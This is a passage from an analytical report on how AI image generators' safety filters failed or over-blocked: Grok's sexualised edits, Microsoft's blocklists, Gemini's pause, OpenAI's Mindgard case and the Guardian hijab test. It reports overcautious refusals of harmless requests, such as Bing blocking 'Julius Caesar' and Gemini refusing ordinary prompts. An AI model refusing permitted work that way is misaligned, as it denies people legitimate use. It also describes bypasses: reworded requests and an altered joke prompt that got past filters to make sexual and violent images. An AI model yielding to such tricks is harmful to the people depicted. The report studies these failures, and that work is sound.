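or 81 to 121 pictures. Each picture in the sample stands for about 231 in the full set (4.62 million / 20,000), which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. For the 65% of pictures that were sexualised, the same kind of error is less than one percentage point.

Differences in method can matter much more than sampling error. Bouchaud's sample was the same size as the CCDH's, but only 30 of its pictures showed girls or young women in minimal attire who appeared to be 18 or younger. Multiplying by 231, purely for comparison, gives about 6,900, which is less than a third of the CCDH's figure and too large a gap for sampling error to explain. Bouchaud's collection mostly predates the surge, and the CCDH also counted sexual poses.

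Age is also hard to judge from a picture. The median apparent age of the women in Bouchaud's collection was 22.5, so many were close to the boundary between minor and adult. A model that estimated ages slightly too high or too low could considerably change the number of apparent minors.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it covers sexualised images, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

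None of the groups could tell whether the people in the pictures had consented. Under the CCDH's definition, a woman's own beach photograph would count as sexualised if she had asked Grok to brighten it, but an edit that removed a Muslim woman's hijab would not, although AI Forensics considers that a serious harm too.

In 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok, the person making the request was not the author of the original post. This is the best indirect evidence about consent, and it makes it likely that most of the sexualised edits were made without consent. It isn't enough to estimate a percentage, because the figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot and the author of a post isn't always the person in the photograph.

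### Three restrictions in ten weeks

xAI and X narrowed access in steps. Sources differ by a day on the January dates.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could get pictures from Grok's public account | X's "Edit image" feature and Grok's website and app, for all users |
| 14 January | The public account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Sexual content on Grok's website and app |
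| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could use Grok Imagine, the image generator on the website and app | Grok Imagine, for subscribers |

The January paywall probably reduced the number of pictures sharply. Verified users made 22% of them before the change and almost all of them afterwards. If those users kept making pictures at the same rate, total output would have fallen by about 78%. But the paywall applied equally to sexualised and harmless edits, and AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the capability rather than removing it.

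The only published before-and-after comparison is of what the account's pictures showed. Around half showed people in minimal attire in late December, compared with fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics took the drop as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. The drop came before or just as X announced its ban on revealing clothing, so X may have begun filtering before the announcement. Users asking for fewer such edits after the public outcry could also explain some of the drop. Nobody outside the company knows how many requests the account refused.

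The new rule was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis after the change but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Pictures made on Grok's website and app are private by default, so the counts on X exclude them. AI Forensics examined two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that some of the people shown may have been minors. AI Forensics doesn't explain in its brief how it selected the conversations, so they may not be typical. Still, they show that the number of sexualised images on X could fall while people kept using Grok elsewhere to make more explicit content.

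Reuters reported two tests of Grok in an investigation published in February. In the second test, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), which is consistent with a true rate of about 52% to 80% on prompts of that kind. The rate was lower than in the first test, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. The reporters had not asked for full nudity or explicit sex. According to InternetUA, Grok sometimes complied even when told that the people pictured had not consented.

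WIRED reported in June that people could still find sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) drew attention to the promises xAI made in January. Users were reportedly still making such pictures too. Improving the generator's filter does not remove pictures already stored, which have to be deleted separately.

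### A failed filter or a decision not to filter

A filter fails when the vendor sets it to stop a kind of picture and one gets through. A vendor makes a choice when it permits the picture, or when it could run a filter and doesn't. A more accurate classifier can reduce failures but won't stop pictures that the vendor has decided to allow. The Grok episode involved both:

| Pictures | xAI's or X's stated rule | Most likely explanation |
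|---|---|---|
| Fictional adult sexual content | Allowed | Choice |
| Sexualised pictures of children | Prohibited | Filter failure, or no adequate filter |
| Real adults in bikinis on X, before 14 January | A general ban on unwanted sexual content | Mostly choice |
| The same edits by the public account, after 14 January | Prohibited | Filter failure |
| The same edits on the website and app, after 14 January | The restriction on the public account did not apply | Choice |

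The strongest evidence that allowing these images was a choice is that other companies were already refusing such requests. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined to produce images. X's quick reduction in January is further evidence, as is the decision to restrict the public account but not the app. xAI had also had months of warning, because 404 Media reported on the undressing requests in May 2025.

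The pictures of children are harder to classify. X prohibited them, so each one broke its rules. But Vergnolle cites internal documents that supposedly show Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Assigning so few people to prevent prohibited images is a choice about resources, even if each miss looks like a filter failure. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The staffing figure is consistent with that argument but doesn't establish the motive. Internal records might, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its records about Grok until the end of 2026.

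xAI's public position placed responsibility mainly on users. In early January, X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as reported in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Like an account ban, such a penalty comes only after the picture exists, and with Grok's public account it came after the picture had appeared online.

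On 14 January, Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. The CCDH's count, which includes children in swimwear, does not contradict this. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) is harder to reconcile with his statement. It describes topless pictures of girls on a dark-web forum, but the evidence that Grok made them was the claims of the users who shared them.

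### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines restored access on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools, Malaysia on 23 January after X added safety measures, and Indonesia on 1 February. These governments obtained commitments quickly, but the blocks also cut off everyone there who used Grok for other purposes. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks probably added to the pressure behind the 14 January restriction, although Britain and California had also opened investigations by then.

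Investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It was still issuing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026). British and Irish data-protection authorities opened cases in February, and French investigators searched X's Paris offices that month. Musk did not attend a hearing in Paris in April. By March, Irish police had 244 open investigations into pictures linked to Grok, about half of them involving suspected child sexual abuse material. In June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

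The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act was still undecided on 3 December. The Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. According to Vergnolle, X had published three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely related to it. AI Forensics points out a gap in the Act, which in January did not cover Grok's separate website and app.

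Victims and public authorities have also gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over fake sexual pictures of her. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore brought a consumer-protection case. Plaintiffs in one case allege that xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails".

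Asato's case could affect filters more directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that she sued in June over sexualised fakes and asked the High Court in July to order permanent safeguards. Her lawyers say it is the first case to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer. The order she seeks could require xAI to change the generator, whereas damages would compensate for pictures already made.

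### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

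The ban covers more than apps built to make such pictures. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company also breaks it by selling a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent these pictures and correct reported misuse, if the pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A company that decides not to filter can therefore break the law even if it never intended anyone to make these pictures. The ban applies to AI systems as products, so it can cover Grok's website and app as well as its account on X.

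The law doesn't prescribe a particular filter. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which explain the law but are not binding on their own, list options such as cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. Tests like Reuters' comparison could become important evidence, because a company will find it hard to argue that refusing a plain request was technically impossible if several rivals refuse it.

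According to the recitals, corrective measures for open-weight models should be reasonable given how the company released the system. This does not settle how much a developer must do before release.

Most of the bikini edits that made Grok notorious would probably remain legal under this ban, because its recitals exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show explicit activity. The ban would probably cover a minority of the CCDH's estimated 3 million pictures, but the number is unknown because the counts don't separate bikinis from transparent clothing or nudity. Other laws may still apply to the rest. The ban also excludes edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of a sexual act, such as brightening an existing nude photograph.

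The digital-rights group EDRi argues in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the new prohibitions and used the wrong process to add them. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones against X. The new ban fills a gap by covering standalone generators, but it will need enforcement too. On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), though it was too early to judge the ban's eventual effect. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms (Euronews, *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026).

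## Incidents, complaints and the changes vendors made

xAI restricted Grok after press reports and government pressure. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have also changed their filters after bad publicity, often within days. Several of these changes were crude or left part of the problem in place. At Microsoft, users were still complaining about refusals of harmless requests almost two years after launch.

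### Microsoft: harmless names and words

From autumn 2023, Microsoft offered OpenAI's DALL·E 3, with Microsoft's own filters added, in products including Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot Designer. Bing Image Creator had launched that March with a prompt filter so strict that the word "Bing" set off a content warning. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, wrote at the time that the company "had to be on the safe side at launch", according to Neowin's *Microsoft is looking into some aggressive content filtering in Bing Image Creator*.

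In September 2023, a reporter found that Bing's image generator refused every prompt containing the full name "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", even for a picture of Caesar petting a cat. It accepted "Caesar" alone, as well as Nero, Caligula, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler, but refused Hitler, Stalin, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* suggests that the system may have associated Caesar with paintings of his assassination, though that wouldn't explain Marcus Aurelius. It also suggests that a popular joke about men and the Roman Empire may have produced enough requests to trigger an abuse detector.

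A refusal that depends on an exact name, regardless of the rest of the prompt, suggests a blocklist, but Microsoft did not confirm that it used one. A spokesperson said only that the company was taking "a measured approach", which might block prompts that people did not see as harmful, and that it would adjust the tool in response to feedback.

More complaints followed in early October. Users got warnings when they asked for images of a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer and a cat in a cowboy hat and boots. Parakhin replied that this was weird and he was checking. Unlike the deliberate strictness in March, this seems to have been a mistake.

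Microsoft also briefly banned the word "Disney" in 2023, while people were using the tool to make pictures with Disney's logo, as 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won't Incur Disney's Wrath* describes. Blocklists are convenient in an emergency because a company can add or remove an entry very quickly. But this entry did not solve the copyright problem, since the tool was still producing Disney characters in March 2024.

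### Microsoft: the pictures of Taylor Swift

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post was viewed more than 47 million times before it was removed. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram group where people used Microsoft Designer to make sexual images of celebrities.

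Microsoft said that it could not reproduce such pictures with its tools, that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them. It still strengthened its filtering of prompts "out of an abundance of caution". 404 Media then confirmed that the known ways around the filter had stopped working, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. All this happened within about a week.

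There is good evidence that people in these groups misused Designer, but weaker evidence that the pictures that went viral were made with it. That weaker evidence is based on where the pictures first appeared and which tools people there discussed. GeekWire wrote that the pictures' origin was unclear.

Microsoft's statement and 404 Media's account may both be accurate. A filter can run as designed and still miss a request that contains no explicit words, or a picture that scores just below its threshold. The user then gets a prohibited image, though Microsoft might not call that a bypass.

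Microsoft said its fix was a change to the prompt filter. OpenAI had already found, while testing DALL·E 3, that harmless words could produce prohibited pictures. Blocking the wordings people had shared online could therefore stop those requests but do little to stop other prompts that produced similar pictures.

The tighter filter may also have blocked harmless requests. On 7 February 2024, an anonymous user complained on a Microsoft forum, under the title *Why is "Hermione Granger" being blocked?*, that Bing had begun refusing the Harry Potter character's name in a prompt for a restaurant scene that had worked the night before. A few days later, another user wrote that every other character in the series still worked. By April, users were reporting blocks on Severus Snape and the actors' names.

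The timing fits an effort to protect real actresses, since prompts for a film character often produce the actor's face. Copyright is another possible reason, though a copyright filter would probably have blocked more of the characters at once. The forum posts are good evidence that the tool's behaviour changed, but they don't show why it changed.

### Microsoft: Shane Jones's warnings

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on the image generator, tested it in his spare time. He had been warning about it for almost two months when the Swift pictures appeared.

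| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Jones reported a vulnerability in DALL·E 3 to his managers and to Microsoft's internal security system, which closed the case the same day and referred him to OpenAI |
| 9 December | He sent the details to OpenAI through its website and, by his account, got no reply |
| 14 December | He posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3, then deleted it after his manager said Microsoft's lawyers demanded it |
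| 30 January 2024 | He wrote to Washington state's attorney general and to members of Congress |
| 6 March | He wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board |
| By 8 March | Microsoft had blocked several of the terms he had complained about |

The change came 98 days after Jones's first report and two days after his letters to the regulator and the board. The 98-day figure slightly overstates the delay, because his complaint had broadened since his first report. In December he reported a way around the safeguards. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated it and found that it did not bypass their filters. Jones said on 30 January that nobody at Microsoft had yet contacted him to discuss his concerns.

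By March, the Microsoft whistleblower's main concern was that harmless requests could produce harmful pictures. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his letter, which said that a request for a car accident sometimes produced a picture that also included a sexualised woman. The companies had said that his December technique for bypassing the filters did not work, but this did not address his concern, because users could get such pictures without bypassing a filter.

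Jones also told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already addressed many of these problems, although ChatGPT used the same DALL·E 3 model. This was only his observation, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' later finding that DALL·E 3 behaved differently in ChatGPT and in the API. Microsoft could probably have reduced the problem without waiting for a new model from OpenAI.

Like Jones, the artist Josh McDuffie reported problems. In late December he showed that Copilot Designer could produce gory pictures of well-known politicians, and said he had been writing to Microsoft for weeks without an answer, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

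### What Microsoft blocked in March 2024

The new blocks covered the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), all of which had reportedly led to disturbing images. The tool also began rejecting requests for images of children playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

Jones had complained about violence that the generator itself added to pictures about abortion politics, but Microsoft responded by blocking requests that used the terms "pro-choice" and "pro-life". A teacher who wanted a poster of two peaceful demonstrations could no longer use those terms to ask for it. Microsoft acknowledged in Copilot's refusal message that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake".

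After the March changes, the broadcaster CNBC still got bloody car accidents and sexualised women from a plain request. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* describes a similar trial in which the tool refused one wording of a harmless request but accepted another with the same meaning, and produced no sexualised women. Each trial produced only a few pictures, so the difference in results could easily be due to chance. Together, the trials show that the changes blocked some words but did not reliably prevent the pictures that had caused the complaint.

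In December 2024, users were again complaining about refusals. Windows Latest (2024) reported that the words "short black hair" could trigger a warning in a request for an anime picture. If a prompt hinted at violence, the tool seemed to replace it with words about kindness and belonging, and it sometimes drew dogs that nobody had asked for. One user called it "borderline unusable".

These complaints show that the promised tuning had not ended the problem. Whether it had grown or shrunk since the Caesar complaints is unknown, because nobody has published a refusal rate for Bing Image Creator over this period.

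### Google: six months without pictures of people

Google began letting its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo (2024) reported that about three weeks later, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini would not draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February, the same week the pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

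A day later, Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce the same ethnicity, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some ordinary prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

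Of these faults, only the excess caution is over-blocking in the usual sense. The historical errors came from a measure meant to correct a bias, and they resemble ChatGPT's addition of human beings to a scene about potato kings. A rule that adds variety to the people in every image may suit a prompt for a person walking a dog, but it will produce errors when the prompt asks for a Viking.

Raghavan's account is unusually frank for a vendor, but he doesn't explain how the mistakes happened. He doesn't say whether Google changed the prompts, the model or both, or how a model already in use became more cautious "over time". A model's weights don't change by themselves, so Google presumably adjusted something after launch, perhaps in response to earlier complaints. Raghavan also gives no refusal rate.

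Google's pause blocked every picture of a person, including the football players and dog walkers that Gemini drew well. Google could justify such a broad block for a few days while it worked out what was wrong, but it took about six months to restore the feature.

Google began to bring back pictures of people in late August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3. Its *New in Gemini* announced an early version for paying users, starting in English. Google said it had improved its evaluations and used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, but it published no results from either. It still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

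One of the faults, the refusals, may have persisted in some form after the repair, since Nano Banana 2 often returned no image for prompts about race in Dai and colleagues' 2026 test. That test used a different model and didn't measure the 2024 problem directly, but it suggests that Google still had trouble with requests that name a group.

### Google Earth: a feature withdrawn after one day

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a real place and type what they wanted to see there. Researchers who rely on satellite pictures objected at once, and Google quickly rolled the tool back. According to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026), experts warned that convincing fakes could damage public trust and make fact-checking harder.

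Google withdrew the tool the next day. It said professionals had found useful applications, but people were also sharing screenshots that appeared to break its policies, so it would work on "stronger guardrails" (NPR, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026).

Google confirmed both the problem and the withdrawal, so this case is well documented. It also shows why a filter has to take account of the product around the generator, since inspecting only a picture's content cannot detect harm that depends on where the picture appears. A picture of a damaged building may be harmless on its own and break no rule about violence or sex, but the same picture on top of a real map, in a service that people use to check what happened in a war, can pass for evidence.

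### Midjourney and election pictures

Midjourney, a hosted generator, dealt with the 2024 US presidential election by blocking names. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested it in August 2024, it refused all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Such a rule is easy to enforce and check, but it also blocks political cartoons and ordinary illustrations of both men, and it doesn't prevent forged election pictures that show neither of them.

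A later test of Google's Nano Banana Pro helps show how much a block on names can achieve. For *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (2025), Chomnalez and Rubinson asked the generator for a picture supporting each of 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025. There were five claims each about health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East and major brands, and five from Russian influence operations. The generator produced all 30 pictures on the first attempt, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 88% or higher on similar claims.

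One picture showed people tampering with a ballot drop box in Arizona, to support a false story about a city council election. Others imitated news broadcasts. Only nine of the 30 prompts involved public figures, so even a perfect block on their names would have left at least 21 prompts untouched, including the one for the ballot box picture.

The generator also added convincing details that no one had requested. It put a real news presenter into one fake broadcast and added the name of a company's chief executive to a fake social media post. Neither person was named in the prompts, so a prompt filter could not have detected them, but an output filter that recognises faces and reads text in images might have.

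It's harder to tell how many of the 30 pictures were filter failures. Google's general policy forbids misleading people about elections and health, but the same picture could be used in a lesson on spotting forgeries, and the request alone doesn't show which use the person intends. Chomnalez and Rubinson did not test harmless requests, so their result can't show how many legitimate pictures a stricter filter would have blocked. Still, the system accepted all 30 known falsehoods, so there is little sign that it tries to block them.

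Google said in August 2024 that Gemini did not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Fifteen months later, its Nano Banana Pro drew Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on request, and NewsGuard found no public policy against such pictures. Google seems to have dropped the earlier restriction, at least for this product. Google relied partly on two watermarks, a visible one that users could crop out and an invisible one that only detection software could read. When NewsGuard asked for comment, Google asked to see the pictures but did not comment after that.

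OpenAI's September 2026 tests included a political category, but a system could do well on it and still produce a convincing fake picture of a ballot box, because such a picture may contain no politician, party or slogan.

### OpenAI: from blocking public figures to an opt-out

In January 2024, in response to Jones's letter, OpenAI said that ChatGPT and the DALL·E API declined requests that asked for a public figure by name. It reversed this policy in March 2025 with GPT-4o's image generator, which allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out.

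OpenAI introduced the looser rule with the GPT-4o system, which it described as "significantly more capable" than DALL·E 3. A year later, OpenAI warned that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.0 could, without safeguards, make political and sexual deepfakes more convincing.

There are good reasons to replace a ban on public figures with an opt-out. A ban blocks satire, history posters and many other harmless pictures along with the forgeries, and DALL·E 3's ban never worked completely. But an opt-out requires the people who might be harmed to act. It protects only those who know about it, and only when the system recognises them. OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3 showed that a list of names is not enough to do that.

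Between September 2023 and August 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and Google blocked at least some pictures of real politicians. By December 2025, OpenAI and Google allowed them.

### OpenAI: the Mindgard report

In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard told the BBC that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent pictures. The prompt was a slightly altered version of a popular joke instruction and did not say what the picture should show. According to the BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished, the results included pictures of a dead woman covered in blood, another woman tied up and gagged, and nudity.

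The BBC saw the prompt in use and some of the pictures, so there is little doubt that the failure was real. The report doesn't give the number of attempts, so we don't know how often it happened. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, which gives it a reason to publicise striking results.

Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believed OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers made further small changes and still got disturbing pictures.

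Something similar had happened after Mindgard found that people could use ChatGPT to make nude fakes of real individuals. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers said another method still worked and showed the BBC a new picture made with it.

Unsurprisingly, a safeguard against one type of prompt failed. A prompt filter has almost nothing to detect when the prompt doesn't mention the prohibited content, and small changes in wording can easily get around a block on that prompt. OpenAI's output filter should have been much more likely to catch the pictures the BBC saw, but they had passed that filter too.

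Part of the explanation may be OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT, which prohibits extreme gore and erotica but makes exceptions for artistic, historical, scientific and news contexts. A monitor might have classified a bloody crime scene as fiction, which OpenAI generally allows. That explanation is less plausible for the image of the bound and gagged woman, because OpenAI bans sexual violence.

Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating AI models who was not involved in the research, told the BBC that protecting these systems was "a game of cat and mouse". When Mindgard used the same technique on Grok in July, the pictures looked more stylised than ChatGPT's, according to Axios. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

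### The Guardian's test of hijab removal

On 1 October 2026, the Guardian reported that it had given several chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. The test followed a post by Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament, of a picture of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab and long sleeves. It was unclear whether he had used AI. The results below come from Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's article. A dash means the summary gives no result.

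| Item to remove | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijab | Removed | Removed | Refused, then removed after a reworded request |
| Sikh turban | Removed | – | Refused, then removed after a reworded request |
| Nun's habit | Removed | – | Removed |
| Dress | Refused | Refused | – |

Anthropic's Claude had no image generator but replied that it would not make such an edit to a picture of a real woman. That reply is weaker evidence than an actual refusal from a system that could make the edit.

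ChatGPT and Grok seem to have applied a rule about nudity, refusing to remove a dress because that exposes the body but agreeing to remove a hijab because that exposes only hair. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that such edits may not clearly break the rules but are still harmful. If that is right, a more accurate nudity classifier would not prevent them, because the vendors would first have to decide that they are violations.

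Gemini's results look more like unreliable enforcement. It first refused to remove the hijab on the grounds that it should not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but then complied with a reworded request. It also removed the nun's habit without objection. Someone who saw only the first refusal would greatly overestimate the protection.

The test used too few pictures to measure failure rates or show that any company treats one religion worse than another. The woman in the picture was also invented, and a vendor could defensibly allow the edit for an invented character but refuse it for a real person, though the system would need some way to tell them apart. The chatbots' explanations of their own decisions are weak evidence too, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without access to the filter that acted.

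Grok offered to change the invented woman's dress to underwear. xAI's restrictions on such edits cover real people, so the offer may not have broken them. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment to the Guardian.

### How the changes turned out

| Trigger | Change and timing | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints that Bing blocked harmless prompts, 2023 | Microsoft promised to adjust the filter | Users made similar complaints in December 2024 |
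| Sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | Microsoft tightened its prompt filter within about a week | Known workarounds stopped, but users soon reported new blocks on fictional characters |
| Jones's warnings, from December 2023 | Microsoft blocked several terms within two days of the March letters | Violent and sexualised pictures still appeared, while harmless requests failed |
| Wrong history and refusals in Gemini, February 2024 | Google paused all pictures of people within days | The feature began to return after six months |
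| US election, 2024 | Midjourney blocked Biden and Trump | The block worked in NewsGuard's August 2024 test |
| False-claim test of Nano Banana Pro, December 2025 | Google gave NewsGuard no comment | Unknown |
| Mindgard's findings, May 2026 | OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it | Researchers got past them with small changes |
| Fake satellite pictures, July 2026 | Google withdrew the tool after one day | Google said it would build stronger safeguards |
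| Hijab test, October 2026 | The companies declined to comment | Unknown |

Only withdrawing a feature stopped the problem completely, but it also stopped every legitimate use. Blocking particular words or prompts was quick, but users could still make the same pictures in other ways. Vendors could also loosen a filter quickly, as Stability AI did when it relaxed the data filter for Stable Diffusion within weeks of releasing version 2.0.

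Vendors in the table seem to act mainly in response to press attention. Windows Central wrote that Microsoft often made adjustments only after pictures made headlines. The cases of Jones and Mindgard support this view, since both had reported problems privately and got little response until the matter became public.

But a record built from news stories would look like this even if vendors usually acted promptly. Suppose a company receives 100 private reports of filter failures and fixes 80 within a week. Journalists don't write about those, but they hear about five of the other 20, and the company fixes the five as soon as the stories appear. The public record then contains five cases, all fixed only after press coverage. A company that ignored all 100 reports until the same five stories appeared would leave an identical record.

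News coverage also favours famous victims. SiliconANGLE (2024) remarked that deepfakes became worthy of a White House briefing only once Taylor Swift was the target. A fake of someone unknown is less likely to be reported, and so less likely to lead to a vendor change that outsiders can date.

News outlets cover over-blocking mostly when it is funny, as when a generator refuses to draw Julius Caesar with a cat. A nurse who can't get a diagram for a leaflet will probably use something else rather than report the problem. The record therefore contains very little evidence of how many ordinary requests failed or which groups of users were most affected.

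Correct refusals rarely make the news. Grok's rivals refused Reuters' test prompts, typically with a warning about non-consensual content, according to The Independent. The public learned of those refusals because Reuters needed something to compare Grok with.

Follow-up testing is the weakest part of the record. Reporters often repeat a failed test within days of a fix but seldom repeat it a year later. Microsoft's block on the workarounds used to generate images of Taylor Swift passed an early check in January 2024, but that check covered only the methods known at the time.

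## What the record implies for filters on more capable models

Developers also put filters on language models, to keep them from helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. The record of image generators suggests four predictions about how such filters will perform as models become more capable:

- Layers of filters will reduce harm but not to zero.
- Tightening a filter will cost legitimate use unless the filter also gets better at judging context.
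- Filters will bind users only where the vendor keeps control of the weights.
- A vendor's willingness to filter will matter as much as its technique.

All four assume that filtering dangerous knowledge resembles filtering harmful pictures. The most direct way to test this is with image generators that can write readable instructions.

### Pictures that contain instructions

A bioweapons expert found that a few of ChatGPT Images 2.0's infographics might help a novice, so OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology. A reasoning monitor stops generation if any uploaded or finished image breaks the biological policy.

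OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for signs of misuse, using human reviewers and reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology. The models use the image monitor's findings among other signals. OpenAI's defence against dangerous biology therefore has much the same layers as its defence against sexual pictures, but reviewing for it requires much more expertise.

OpenAI published no error rates from its test of the monitor on 772 images. Even if the monitor had caught every one, its true miss rate on similar images could be as high as about 0.4% (3/772, a standard rule of thumb for a test with no failures). OpenAI describes all 772 images as belonging to the risk category, yet it also reports on precision, and measuring precision requires some harmless images that the monitor might wrongly block. The set presumably included borderline cases, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

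Keeping these safeguards for Images 2.5, which tested below the threshold for high biological capability, may block some legitimate pictures, such as a teacher's diagram of how a toxin affects nerves. The precaution is still reasonable because OpenAI tested only what the image model could produce by itself. A user might get a more dangerous infographic by first having a stronger chat model write the text.

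### Where the comparison breaks down

The harm from sexual fakes grows roughly with their number, since each one can hurt another person. With weapons instructions, the first success may cause most of the harm, because the person who gets them can reuse and share them. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 hostile requests and misses one in 1,000, so that on average one gets through. Halving the miss rate halves that average but only lowers the chance that at least one gets through from 63% to 39%.

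Dangerous knowledge is also harder to recognise than nudity, which almost anyone can spot. A page of laboratory instructions is hard to judge by how it looks, because an alarming page can be wrong and one that reads like a textbook can be accurate enough to be dangerous. That makes automated grading less trustworthy and human checking slower, since few people are qualified to do it.

A request to edit a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, and a question about viruses doesn't show who is asking or why, so both kinds of filter work without that information. The asker's identity and purpose are easier to check than consent. A researcher can prove where they work, but a user can't easily prove that a colleague agreed to an edit, because the proof would have to come from the colleague. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, planned a programme to give selected biology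 researchers access to its Fable 5 model without the biological filters.

Account monitoring should work better against large projects than against single pictures, because a cyberattack usually takes many steps, while a sexual fake takes only one successful request. Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, although this gives those customers less privacy.

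When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This safeguard makes sense if the danger lies in what the stronger model can add. It has no good equivalent for sexual pictures, because a weaker image generator can still undress someone in a photograph.

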